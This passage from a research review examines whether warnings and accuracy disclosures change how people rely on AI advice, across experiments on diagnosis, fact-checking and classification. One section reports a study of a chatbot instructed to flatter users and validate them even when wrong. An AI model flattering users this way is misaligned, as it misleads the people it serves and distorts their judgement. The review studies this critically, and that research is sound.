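A few observations can be enough to cast serious doubt on a claimed accuracy rate. Suppose a developer says a tool is right 90% of the time, and a user suspects the real rate is 60%. If the tool is right on six of her first ten cases, that result is about 22 times as likely at 60% accuracy as at 90%. Unless she had very good reason to believe the developer, she should now think the lower rate more likely.

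Users can judge a tool's accuracy from experience only if they find out whether it was right. A doctor may get a firm diagnosis within days, but a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released, and one who grants it may wait two years to find out. Where feedback is this poor, users depend much more on the stated accuracy figure, and if it is wrong, they are unlikely to discover that from experience.

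## Experiments with general warnings that AI can be wrong

Developers usually give chatbot users a short general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", rather than an accuracy figure or a list of untested uses. Users are left to decide how much the warning should matter. Researchers have tested such warnings in several randomised experiments, with mixed results.

The warning "can make mistakes" applies to every AI system, so unlike "experimental", it gives users no reason to trust one tool less than another. These experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people act on a brief warning than of how they interpret the word "experimental".

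### A banner on a flattering chatbot

The largest experiment concerned flattery rather than factual mistakes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 participants each discussed a real dispute from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no notice, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

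The mildest banner had no measurable effect. The table shows the effects of the other two banners in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the two measures of the chatbot's influence. If a banner had weakened that influence, participants would have been less convinced that they were right and more willing to make amends.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
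|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All of these effects are small. The largest is −0.18, which means the average person who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of the people who saw no notice did, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not, which is why the paper concludes that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence.

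The evidence that influence didn't change is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. Of the four intervals in the table, only the one for the longer warning and willingness to make amends excludes one. The other three include improvements of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so they are inconclusive.

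The banners' effects on perceptions and on influence also differ less in size than in statistical significance. The fall of 0.11 in trust is significant and the fall of 0.09 in belief in being right is not, but with about 650 people in each group, the difference between them could easily be chance. The researchers report no direct test of this difference, which they would need to show that the banners changed perceptions more than influence. The evidence for a gap is stronger for willingness to make amends, where both estimates are close to zero. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment also gives some support for a gap, because warnings changed people's estimates of reoffending but not their bail decisions.

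All four groups used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced people or what share of that influence a banner might have removed. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would have undone almost a third of the effect if the flattery had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.3, but a tenth if it had raised that belief by 0.9.

The researchers suggest three reasons why a warning might lower trust but not influence. Flattery may work through feelings, and the banners did not measurably change how much participants felt understood and cared for. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it has flattered them (the third-person effect). Finally, a warning may give users a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them more comfortable relying on it. The experiment did not test any of these explanations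 directly.

A simpler reason is that participants had little contrary evidence. They knew their own side of the dispute, and the chatbot agreed with it. A participant who ignored the chatbot entirely because of the warning would return to her earlier view, and she may already have thought she was right. A warning could have more effect when the user has contrary evidence, such as a message from the person she argued with.

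### ChatGPT's own warning

Two experiments tested the warning that ChatGPT's users see: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the first, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students read three descriptions of patients and chose between two diagnoses for each. The researchers wrote the cases so that the symptoms fitted both. After choosing, each student saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half the students also saw the warning, prominently displayed.

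Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title overstates the certainty of this result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to about 32%. The experiment therefore rules out only effects larger than roughly a halving or doubling of the rate.

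Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT that a warning could not lower its influence further. They point out that the average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so 0.15 is the share of cases in which they switched. It isn't comparable with an average from experiments in which people could move part of the way towards a suggested number. A switching rate of 15% could also have fallen further.

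The students seem to have relied too little on the advice. If a student sees two diagnoses as equally likely, even slightly informative advice should decide between them, but most students kept their first choice. A warning that worked as intended would have made this under-reliance worse. A better test would have used cases in which the symptoms clearly favoured one diagnosis and ChatGPT sometimes recommended the other, then checked whether the warning made students rely more on the symptoms.

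The second experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written at the researchers' request. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everybody. The 603 participants were American adults. Some read the article alone, others read it with ChatGPT's warning at the end, and a third group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems can be biased or make things up. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and then their trust in AI-generated information.

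ChatGPT's warning did not significantly change people's trust or how much the article influenced them. The trust results were only about 1.6 times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one, which is very weak evidence of no effect. As the first section noted, the longer passage lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those in the flattery experiment.

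In the same experiment, the article influenced people about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human author called Alex Kennedy. Readers apparently responded to its arguments without thinking much about who had made them, which helps explain why warnings about the source did so little. A flag on a patient's record comes with no argument, so it persuades only people who trust the program. A label that lowers trust in the source should therefore have more effect on a flag or a score than on an essay.

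A correction worked better than a warning. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues debunked the article's claims for some participants after they had read it, which reduced its influence. Only participants who got both the debunking and the advance warning about AI showed no measurable influence. This is the closest these experiments come to combining a notice about the source with contrary evidence, and it suggests that both may be needed to eliminate the influence. But these participants may have differed only slightly from those who got the debunking alone, so it's unclear how much the warning added.

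### Warnings inside the answer

Warnings have looked more useful when researchers put them in the chatbot's own replies. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context.

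For the law questions, following the advice meant switching to it. For the jars, following it can reasonably be defined in several ways, because people could move their answers part of the way toward the advice. In the table, "helpful" advice is advice that would have improved the participant's first answer.

| Task and definition of following | Helpful advice, no warning | Helpful advice, warning | Unhelpful advice, no warning | Unhelpful advice, warning |
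|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions: switched | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: moved towards it at all | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Jars: adopted it almost fully | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the law questions, the warning seems to have made people more selective. They followed less of the unhelpful advice (p = 0.05) but no less of the helpful advice. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people followed both equally often. The ratio rose from 1.17 without the warning to 1.62 with it (p = 0.04).

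In the jar task, the warning mostly made people more cautious. Their weight of advice fell significantly, but the ratio did not measurably improve under any of the three definitions. The warning also did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

A higher ratio doesn't always mean better decisions. In the first section's invented example, the label would have raised the ratio from 1.5 to 1.67 while reducing the number of correct decisions. That is a reason to look at the separate rates before the ratio. This problem doesn't undermine the result on the law questions, where people followed helpful advice at least as often with the warning. But that result rests on two questions. It is also one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main results, so chance alone could have produced a p-value of 0.04 among them.

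The warning also affected confidence on the law questions. People who switched to the chatbot's answer became more confident, but among those who saw the warning, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right. No other group showed this pattern, which suggests that the warning made some people examine the argument more carefully.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested similar warnings in a Canadian university database course in 2024. For bonus marks, 199 students completed an assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For about half of the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The language model wrote these reminders, so the wording varied.

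The tutor handled this question badly, and students lost marks by consulting it. Those who saw the warnings lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. They also changed fewer of their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26). The paper concludes that the warnings made students rely less on bad advice, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.19). The results are encouraging but need repeating with more students.

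Because the tutor's advice was mostly poor, the experiment also can't show how much harm the warnings would have done if the advice had been good. A student who ignored everything the tutor wrote would have appeared to rely on it appropriately.

Even so, students in the classroom experiment had reliable material to compare with the AI's answers, which participants in the other experiments lacked. One student complained that the tutor had confidently contradicted the lecture slides. Another, who had seen the warnings, planned to keep using the tutor but check its answers against lecture content. No student mentioned the warnings in their comments, and the warnings had no significant effect on how much students said they trusted the tutor. If the warnings worked, they may have done so without making much of an impression on students.

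### Why the results differ

Warnings seem to have helped most when participants could check the AI's output against something.

| What the AI advised on | Where the warning appeared | What participants could check it against | Effect on decisions or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal dispute | Banner above the chat | Their own memory | No clear effect |
| Economic policy | After the article | What they already knew | No clear effect |
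| Two possible diagnoses | Displayed with the advice | Symptoms that fitted both | No clear effect |
| Beans in a jar | End of the advice | A photograph with many beans hidden | Less reliance on advice generally |
| Law school test questions | End of the advice | The argument in the question | Less reliance on wrong advice |
| Database homework | End of each reply | Lecture slides and notes | Possibly less reliance on wrong advice |

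This fits the prediction in the first section that a fixed notice makes people more selective only if it directs their attention to the case itself. Someone who rereads a law question may find the flaw in the chatbot's reasoning, but people can't check a bean count this way because some of the beans are hidden. Warnings did help in an experiment by Vicente and Matute, where participants could see evidence against the AI's output.

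The table can't prove this explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways. The three warnings that appeared at the end of the AI's advice or replies are also the three with some sign of an effect. Readers may notice a sentence there more than a banner, or take it more seriously because it seems to come from the adviser. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the same warning either in a banner or at the end of the reply, both for questions that people can check and for questions they can't.

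Making a notice more visible may also change how people work. The pilot study *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) made ChatGPT's warning more prominent. Users took longer to respond and did more to monitor and correct their own work, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were thinking more carefully about when to rely on the AI. But users may also take longer because they are reading the notice or because it has made them unsure. In the experiment with law questions and jars, the written warning added little time and was the only one of three designs to improve the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed. Response time is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people decided.

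None of these experiments lasted long enough to test for habituation, where people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes and saw four pieces of advice. The researchers doubt that a fixed warning would keep its effect and suggest that it may best suit new or occasional users. They propose varying the wording, or showing a warning only when errors are especially likely.

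Participants may also have become habituated to such warnings before the experiments began. Many of the medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's warning often, and those in the group without it still knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The researchers were in effect testing whether seeing a familiar warning once more made a difference. The same problem could weaken a test of "beta", which appears on many products, but a less familiar phrase such as "not yet validated on patients" might avoid it.

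The choice of outcome explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the classroom, any change was in the marks rather than the ratings. Asking people directly how much a warning influenced them is an even worse measure. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to read short passages of advice and rate how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 when the disclaimer was in bold type at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Most of the rating evidently had nothing to do with a disclaimer, so a company that surveyed only users who had seen one would greatly overestimate its effect.

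### Uncertainty about a particular answer

A more specific warning can concern one answer instead of the whole system. The best-known test of this is now dated, since it took place in September 2023 and used answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a chatbot for web search, had given that July. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an AI's answer to each question, which was right half the time, and all could search the web. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" instead.

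Participants who saw the first-person wording agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no expressions of uncertainty. Their own accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording had smaller, non-significant effects. People who had no AI were 74.2% accurate, about the same as the first-person group, so the warnings only made up for the harm done by the AI's poor advice.

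The expressions of uncertainty appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped anyway by prompting people to look elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34.1% of answers that expressed uncertainty and 23.0% of the others. Searching can help someone find out whether a particular answer is right, which general caution cannot do. This supports the idea that a warning works best as a prompt to consult contrary evidence.

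The expressions of uncertainty also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. In the first-person group, accuracy on those questions fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI expressed uncertainty, while accuracy on questions the AI got wrong rose from 43.6% to 52.0%. If the AI is wrong half the time, the 8.4-point gain outweighs the 3.0-point loss. If the effects stayed the same, the loss would outweigh the gain once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. That figure is rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis. A warning that appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong should do better.

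Users may also take a warning as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's respondents said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 attributed it to the AI's inability to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the AI was trying to seem thoughtful, protect its credibility or avoid blame. If users think a warning is there to protect the company, it gives them no reason to doubt a particular answer.

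On average, these reactions don't seem to be strong enough to make warnings backfire. The first-person wording lowered people's willingness to use the AI, and neither wording changed how transparent they thought it was. The banners about flattery lowered trust. But individual users may still react in opposite ways, since some may see an "experimental" label as a developer's honest admission and others as legal protection. A researcher testing the label should therefore ask participants why they think it is there.

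### Describing where a system fails

A warning can also describe the kinds of cases a system handles badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this kind of warning before chatbots were common. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Within each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI described to them as 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help along with notes on its weak points. The notes appeared on ten of the 30 items, all from two groups that the AI handled much worse than the rest, and gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item.

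The notes improved people's accuracy in two ways. They helped people correct the AI's mistakes on items with notes, and people relied on the AI more for items without them. The second effect is sensible because, if the notes mark the AI's weak points, its outputs on the other items are safer to trust. A general warning can't have this effect because it appears on every output.

The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. The flattery experiment is claimed to have found the reverse, with trust falling and influence staying the same. With 25 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest change in the ratings. But a good warning should improve decisions by making people more cautious about some items and less cautious about others, which could leave overall trust unchanged.

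Cabrera and colleagues found that the benefit of the notes depended on the task. A note adds little if the AI's mistakes are already obvious, and someone who can't identify birds may learn from it that the AI is probably wrong but still not know the right answer. They recommend short notes that people can act on, limited to common or serious failures, because users start to ignore constant messages.

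A specific warning isn't always better than a general one. Bo and colleagues also tested a design that highlighted in red or pink the words the language model was least certain of. On the law questions, the share of people who followed unhelpful advice fell from 56% to 38%, but the share who followed helpful advice also fell, though not significantly, from 66% to 52%. People rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlighting reflected how confident the model was in its choice of each word, and a model can be uncertain about wording even when its conclusion is right. The notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment worked better probably because they marked cases where the AI failed more often.

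The developers of an experimental tool may not have the test results to write such notes, but they usually know which cases they left out. A note such as "Not yet tested on patients under 18" needs no error rate, and a doctor can act on it by giving more weight to other evidence when the patient is 15. The note would appear only for patients under 18, so the doctor would see it less often and might be more likely to keep noticing it. None of these experiments tested a notice like this, which combines a status label with a description of where it applies.

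## Experiments that set AI advice against base rates or visible evidence

In many of the experiments described so far, participants had little to compare with the AI's output except their own opinion. The experiments in this section gave participants firmer evidence, such as a stated base rate, a web search or a picture that contained the answer. One set of experiments, on tissue samples, also varied a warning about the AI, and another study varied what participants knew about the AI's accuracy. The others described the AI the same way to everyone, so they show how people weigh its output against such evidence but not whether a label would change that.

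### A very rare disease and a skewed AI

The study closest to the doctor's problem is *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. In it, 46 UK residents diagnosed fictional patients from lists of ten symptoms. Each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, which occurs mainly in the tropics. Participants read that the cold is the most prevalent human disease, influenza is common, and dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They chose a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. Each person judged 120 patients, 60 with each of two AIs.

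The researchers chose symptoms that did not point clearly to any one disease, so the base rates should have had a large influence. They trained one AI on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue, as could happen if a developer collected data during an outbreak. Participants didn't know about this difference. They read that a company was testing two screening tools, which is close to labelling the tools experimental, but everyone read this, so the study can't show whether it made them more careful.

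Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The paper treats this lower rate for dengue as a sign that they did not neglect the base rates. That standard is lenient, because people typically catch more than one cold a year, so symptoms that fit both diseases should almost never lead to a diagnosis of dengue in Europe. As in the cab problem, participants seem to have given the base rate much less weight than it deserved.

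Advice from the evenly trained AI reduced this mistake, lowering the odds that participants chose dengue rather than a cold by 21%. Advice from the skewed AI raised those odds by about 58%. People using the skewed AI also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even before they saw its advice on the next patient. The researchers conclude that the AI's bias gradually strengthened the participants' own. But a long run of dengue diagnoses is some evidence that dengue is more common among these patients than the introduction suggested, so part of the change may have been reasonable.

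These results are tentative. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. Their regression also appears to treat each person's 240 answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

People relied very little on the skewed AI by the standard measures. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the evenly trained AI and 12% of the time with the skewed one. When the participant was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the evenly trained AI and 75% with the skewed one. The two AIs were equally accurate on the patients shown, because the researchers had picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each. The researchers suggest that people disregarded the skewed AI's advice, even when it was right, because they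 noticed that it kept diagnosing dengue.

The scoring may explain some of this apparent under-reliance. The researchers generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was far more common in the task than participants had read. A participant who used the stated base rates would have rejected almost every diagnosis of dengue. When the patient did have dengue, these rejections would have been scored as failures to follow correct advice, even though the reasoning was good. An experiment on labels needs cases that match the base rates it gives participants, so that they aren't penalised for using them.

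Labelling the skewed AI "experimental" would have been fair but might not have helped much, because participants already rejected most of its correct advice and their diagnoses still moved towards dengue. They needed to know the direction of its errors, which they could have learned from a notice such as "trained during a dengue outbreak". An accuracy figure could have misled them, since the AI was right 95% of the time on its training data but only 73% on an even mix of patients.

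### A first impression and an AI's recommendation

Most users know the base rate and have also looked at the case themselves. Kovach and colleagues studied how people combine their own reading of a case with an AI's recommendation, using the AI that judged people's ages from photographs. Each of the 377 participants saw 160 faces. For each face, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. The chance of a $6 bonus gave them a reason to answer truthfully both times.

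The experiment tests how people weigh an AI's output against their own judgement of visible evidence. The researchers call the first answer a prior belief, but it isn't a base rate in this report's sense, because participants never learned that half of the people were over 21.

Kovach and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each by fitting a modified version of Bayes' rule to 60,252 pairs of answers. With all odds expressed in favour of the person being over 21, their estimates give:

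revised odds = (first odds)^0.78 × (likelihood ratio)^0.51 × 1.15

Under Bayes' rule, both powers would be 1 and there would be no final multiplier. The multiplier reflects a slight general tendency to answer "over 21". The weight of 0.51 on the AI's recommendation means people treated it as much weaker evidence than it was. For example, an "under 21" recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 4, but people reacted as though it were about 2. They also underweighted their own first answer, but by less.

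These averages combine two opposite patterns. For cases where the AI disagreed with the participant, the table compares how much people changed their judgments with how much Bayes' rule implies they should have, assuming the AI's errors were independent of what the participant saw in the photograph.

| First estimate that the person was over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average actual change | Change under Bayes' rule |
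|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | Up 29 points | Up 4 points at most |
| Between 40% and 50% | Over 21 | Up 8 points | Up about 24 points |
| Between 50% and 60% | Under 21 | Down 8 points | Down about 32 points |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | Down 20 points | Down 7 points at most |

People who were unsure hardly changed their estimates in response to the AI's recommendation, although it should have largely settled the question for them. People who were almost certain changed their estimates far more than Bayes' rule would justify if their certainty had been well founded. It probably wasn't, because first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time. Many of the people who were certain must have been wrong, so a large change may have been a sensible correction. The small changes by unsure people are harder to justify.

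A simpler rule predicted people's answers better than the modified version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and move part of the way towards 50% if it disagrees. The best fit was about 56% of the way. Disagreement therefore tended to make people less sure, but not to make them adopt the AI's answer. Similarly, a doctor who thought a patient was almost certainly healthy might become uncertain if a program flagged the patient, however accurate the program was.

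Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time, and about one in twelve never changed it. When the AI agreed with someone who was already at least 90% sure, the average change was less than one point. The AI had so little influence in these cases that a label could hardly reduce it. An experiment that averaged over all cases could therefore miss a label's effect when the AI and the participant disagree, which is when the effect matters most.

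Half of the participants saw the AI's accuracy figures. They also read that it was better than most people but worse than the best, and that a leading research team had developed the algorithms. This is almost the opposite of labelling a system "experimental". Yet these participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others, and their final answers were no more accurate.

One reason may be that the information was close to what people already assumed. After the experiment, people who hadn't received it estimated that the AI had been right 67% of the time, on average, while those who had received it estimated 68%, although they had read that the figure was 76%. They may have counted the AI as wrong whenever it disagreed with a judgement they were sure of. The result suggests that a reassuring description has little effect on how people weigh an AI's advice against their own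 judgement. It is weaker evidence about unfavourable descriptions, because accuracy figures in the lie-detection experiment changed reliance when they were well below what people expected.

Even after seeing the AI's recommendations, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI was on its own.

### Why people rely too little on a good AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same under-response in a task where people could look for contrary evidence. Participants judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search on the subject. After answering, participants learned whether the statement was true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. The researchers calibrated its estimates, so that about 90% of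 the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true.

This effectively discloses the AI's accuracy for each output, which is much more informative than a label on the whole system. Participants still didn't make full use of it. When the AI was confident that a statement was true or false, they were significantly less accurate than if they had copied its answer. They also made less effort in these cases, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. The researchers attribute at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers to mistakes in combining the evidence they had.

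People could under-respond because they underrate the AI or overrate themselves. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compared people's answers with and without the AI's estimates. They found that people responded to the AI's estimates by about the right amount but were much too sure of their own information. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had attributed a similar under-response to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between tasks or between experts and lay people.

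This matters for labels because a label changes only what people think of the AI. Suppose a user answers true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time. She disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the AI is right in this disagreement are its usual odds of being right divided by hers. The table shows how a label could change her decision if it convinced her that the AI was right only 70% of the time.

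| What she believes about the AI | Chance the AI is right, given her real accuracy | Chance the AI is right, given the accuracy she believes she has |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 73% | 57% |
| Right 70% of the time | 61% | 44% |

The label makes her reject AI advice she would otherwise follow, but only because she overrates her own accuracy. If she knew her real accuracy, she would follow the AI with or without the label, and she would be correct to do so even if the AI really were right only 70% of the time. Showing users like her their own past accuracy next to the AI's might help them more than any notice about the AI. The experiment did not test this, and its participants remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement.

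Kovach and colleagues' participants gave their first answers a weight of 0.78. This is consistent with this account because the figure measures how much weight people gave an estimate after stating it. If they read too much into a face, their overconfidence had already affected the estimate.

In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. The most accurate was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those cases added almost nothing. The estimates did help when people had to make every decision, and reducing them to three levels worked about as well as showing the full range. A developer who can't give a precise probability for each output may therefore lose little by giving a rough one, as long as it still varies from case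 to case.

Rejecting good advice does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, without running the experiment on people again. With these estimates, the best division of work between people and the AI was only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI. A label that makes users more cautious may therefore do the most harm on a developer's newest models, if these are the most accurate.

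### Visible evidence and a fallible aid

People can rely too little on an AI when it is better than they are and still follow it when they can see that it is wrong. Researchers found the second problem long before modern AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had help from an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. People without the aid performed better than those with it, who missed events it failed to announce and sometimes followed its instructions against both the instruments and their own training.

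*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether a notice helps. In three experiments, participants imagined they were clinicians looking for a rare, invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and participants used the majority colour to decide whether the patient had the disease. The split was 80 to 20, 70 to 30 or 60 to 40, in either direction. Participants first had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

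Participants then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", displayed above each picture. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60-to-40 split in favour of the same colour. Finally, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI, so the experiments also tested whether people had picked up its mistake.

The task gives a clear standard for judging reliance because the picture showed the answer, except in a few evenly split samples in the final part. People could find the answer without help, so they could check the AI's advice against what they saw.

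In the first experiment, 175 students read an introduction to the AI. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The researchers had rounded the real error rate of 16.7% to 20%. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that such systems can help to reduce human error, and about half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

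The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Notice | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
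| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

### How much the notices helped

The first experiment supports telling people the error rate, but not a particular way of wording it. In the second half of the AI-assisted samples, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, and the "80% correct" group did not. The abstract emphasises that stating the risk of error worked better than stating the accuracy, but the direct comparison between these two groups, which is needed to show an effect of wording, was not significant (p = 0.997).

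Earlier research on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute report that Lacson and colleagues (2005) found people used an aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found that both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions than giving no figure, with no difference between the two. Disclosing the rate probably has some benefit, but it is unclear whether "wrong" works better than "correct".

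Even the benefit of disclosure is uncertain in this experiment. When the researchers averaged over all ten of the AI's mistakes and allowed for which colour indicated disease, the differences between the three groups were no longer significant (p = 0.068).

People given no figure made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted samples than in the first, while the informed groups stayed about the same. The researchers had the AI make no mistakes on the first ten samples so that a bad start would not put people off. This early run of good recommendations may have encouraged people without a notice to stop checking. If so, a notice's main benefit may be to stop reliance from growing, and an experiment with only a few decisions would not detect it.

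While the AI was on, the general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third. The two experiments used the same warning and nearly the same procedure, so chance is a likely reason for the difference. Combining their published averages and standard deviations gives a rough estimate that the warning reduced errors by 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). After the AI was switched off, the estimated reduction was about 12 points (about 5 to 18).

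So the warning probably helped, and more reliably with the later, unaided decisions. The paper's own argument for that later benefit in the third experiment is weaker than this combined estimate, because it relies on warned people not differing significantly from those who never had the AI, while unwarned people did. The difference between warned and unwarned people was not itself significant.

The warning undid little of the harm. In the third experiment, participants could see the right answer throughout, and those who never had the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples. The error rate was 35% for people who had the AI without a warning and 32% for those who were warned. The AI's wrong recommendations therefore added about 31 percentage points to the error rate without a warning, and the warning reduced that increase by only three points.

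The task was so easy that these experiments could hardly have detected any harm from a warning. A warned participant who ignored the AI completely would still have classified nearly every sample correctly. The one small exception was in the third experiment, where people without the AI misclassified 13% of one of the other types of sample. The AI was always right about this type, and with its help the error rate fell to 5% for warned people and 3% for unwarned people. Warned people kept most of the benefit, but a harder task would be a much better test of whether they reject good advice.

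The first experiment tested accuracy disclosures and the other two tested a general warning, so none of them tested a status label such as "experimental". The warning followed a sentence praising AI's ability to reduce human error, so readers received a mixed message.

### False alarms and misses on the tissue samples

The researchers also tested whether people react differently to false alarms and misses. For some participants, the AI diagnosed healthy patients with the disease, and for others it missed patients who had it. In the second experiment, unwarned participants followed 35% of the false alarms and 24% of the misses. The warning reduced these figures to 15% and 19%, which suggests that it worked mainly on false alarms.

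That difference could be chance, because the warning's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of mistake. Across all three experiments, people tended to follow false alarms more often than misses, but Vicente and Matute conclude that there is no robust evidence of a difference. Participants were not doctors and were not told how harmful each mistake would be. If the tendency is real, it is understandable, since following up a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a disease. It would also mean that there are more errors for a label to prevent when an experimental program flags too many cases than when it flags too few.

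### Knowing the error rate and following the errors

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group given no figure was the most accurate, with an average estimate of 22.3%, compared with 27.3% for the "20% wrong" group and 35% for the "80% correct" group, but it had also followed the AI's mistakes most often. In the third experiment, most people with the AI reported noticing errors, and both warned and unwarned people put the error rate at about 20%. They still made around eight times as many errors on these samples as people without the AI.

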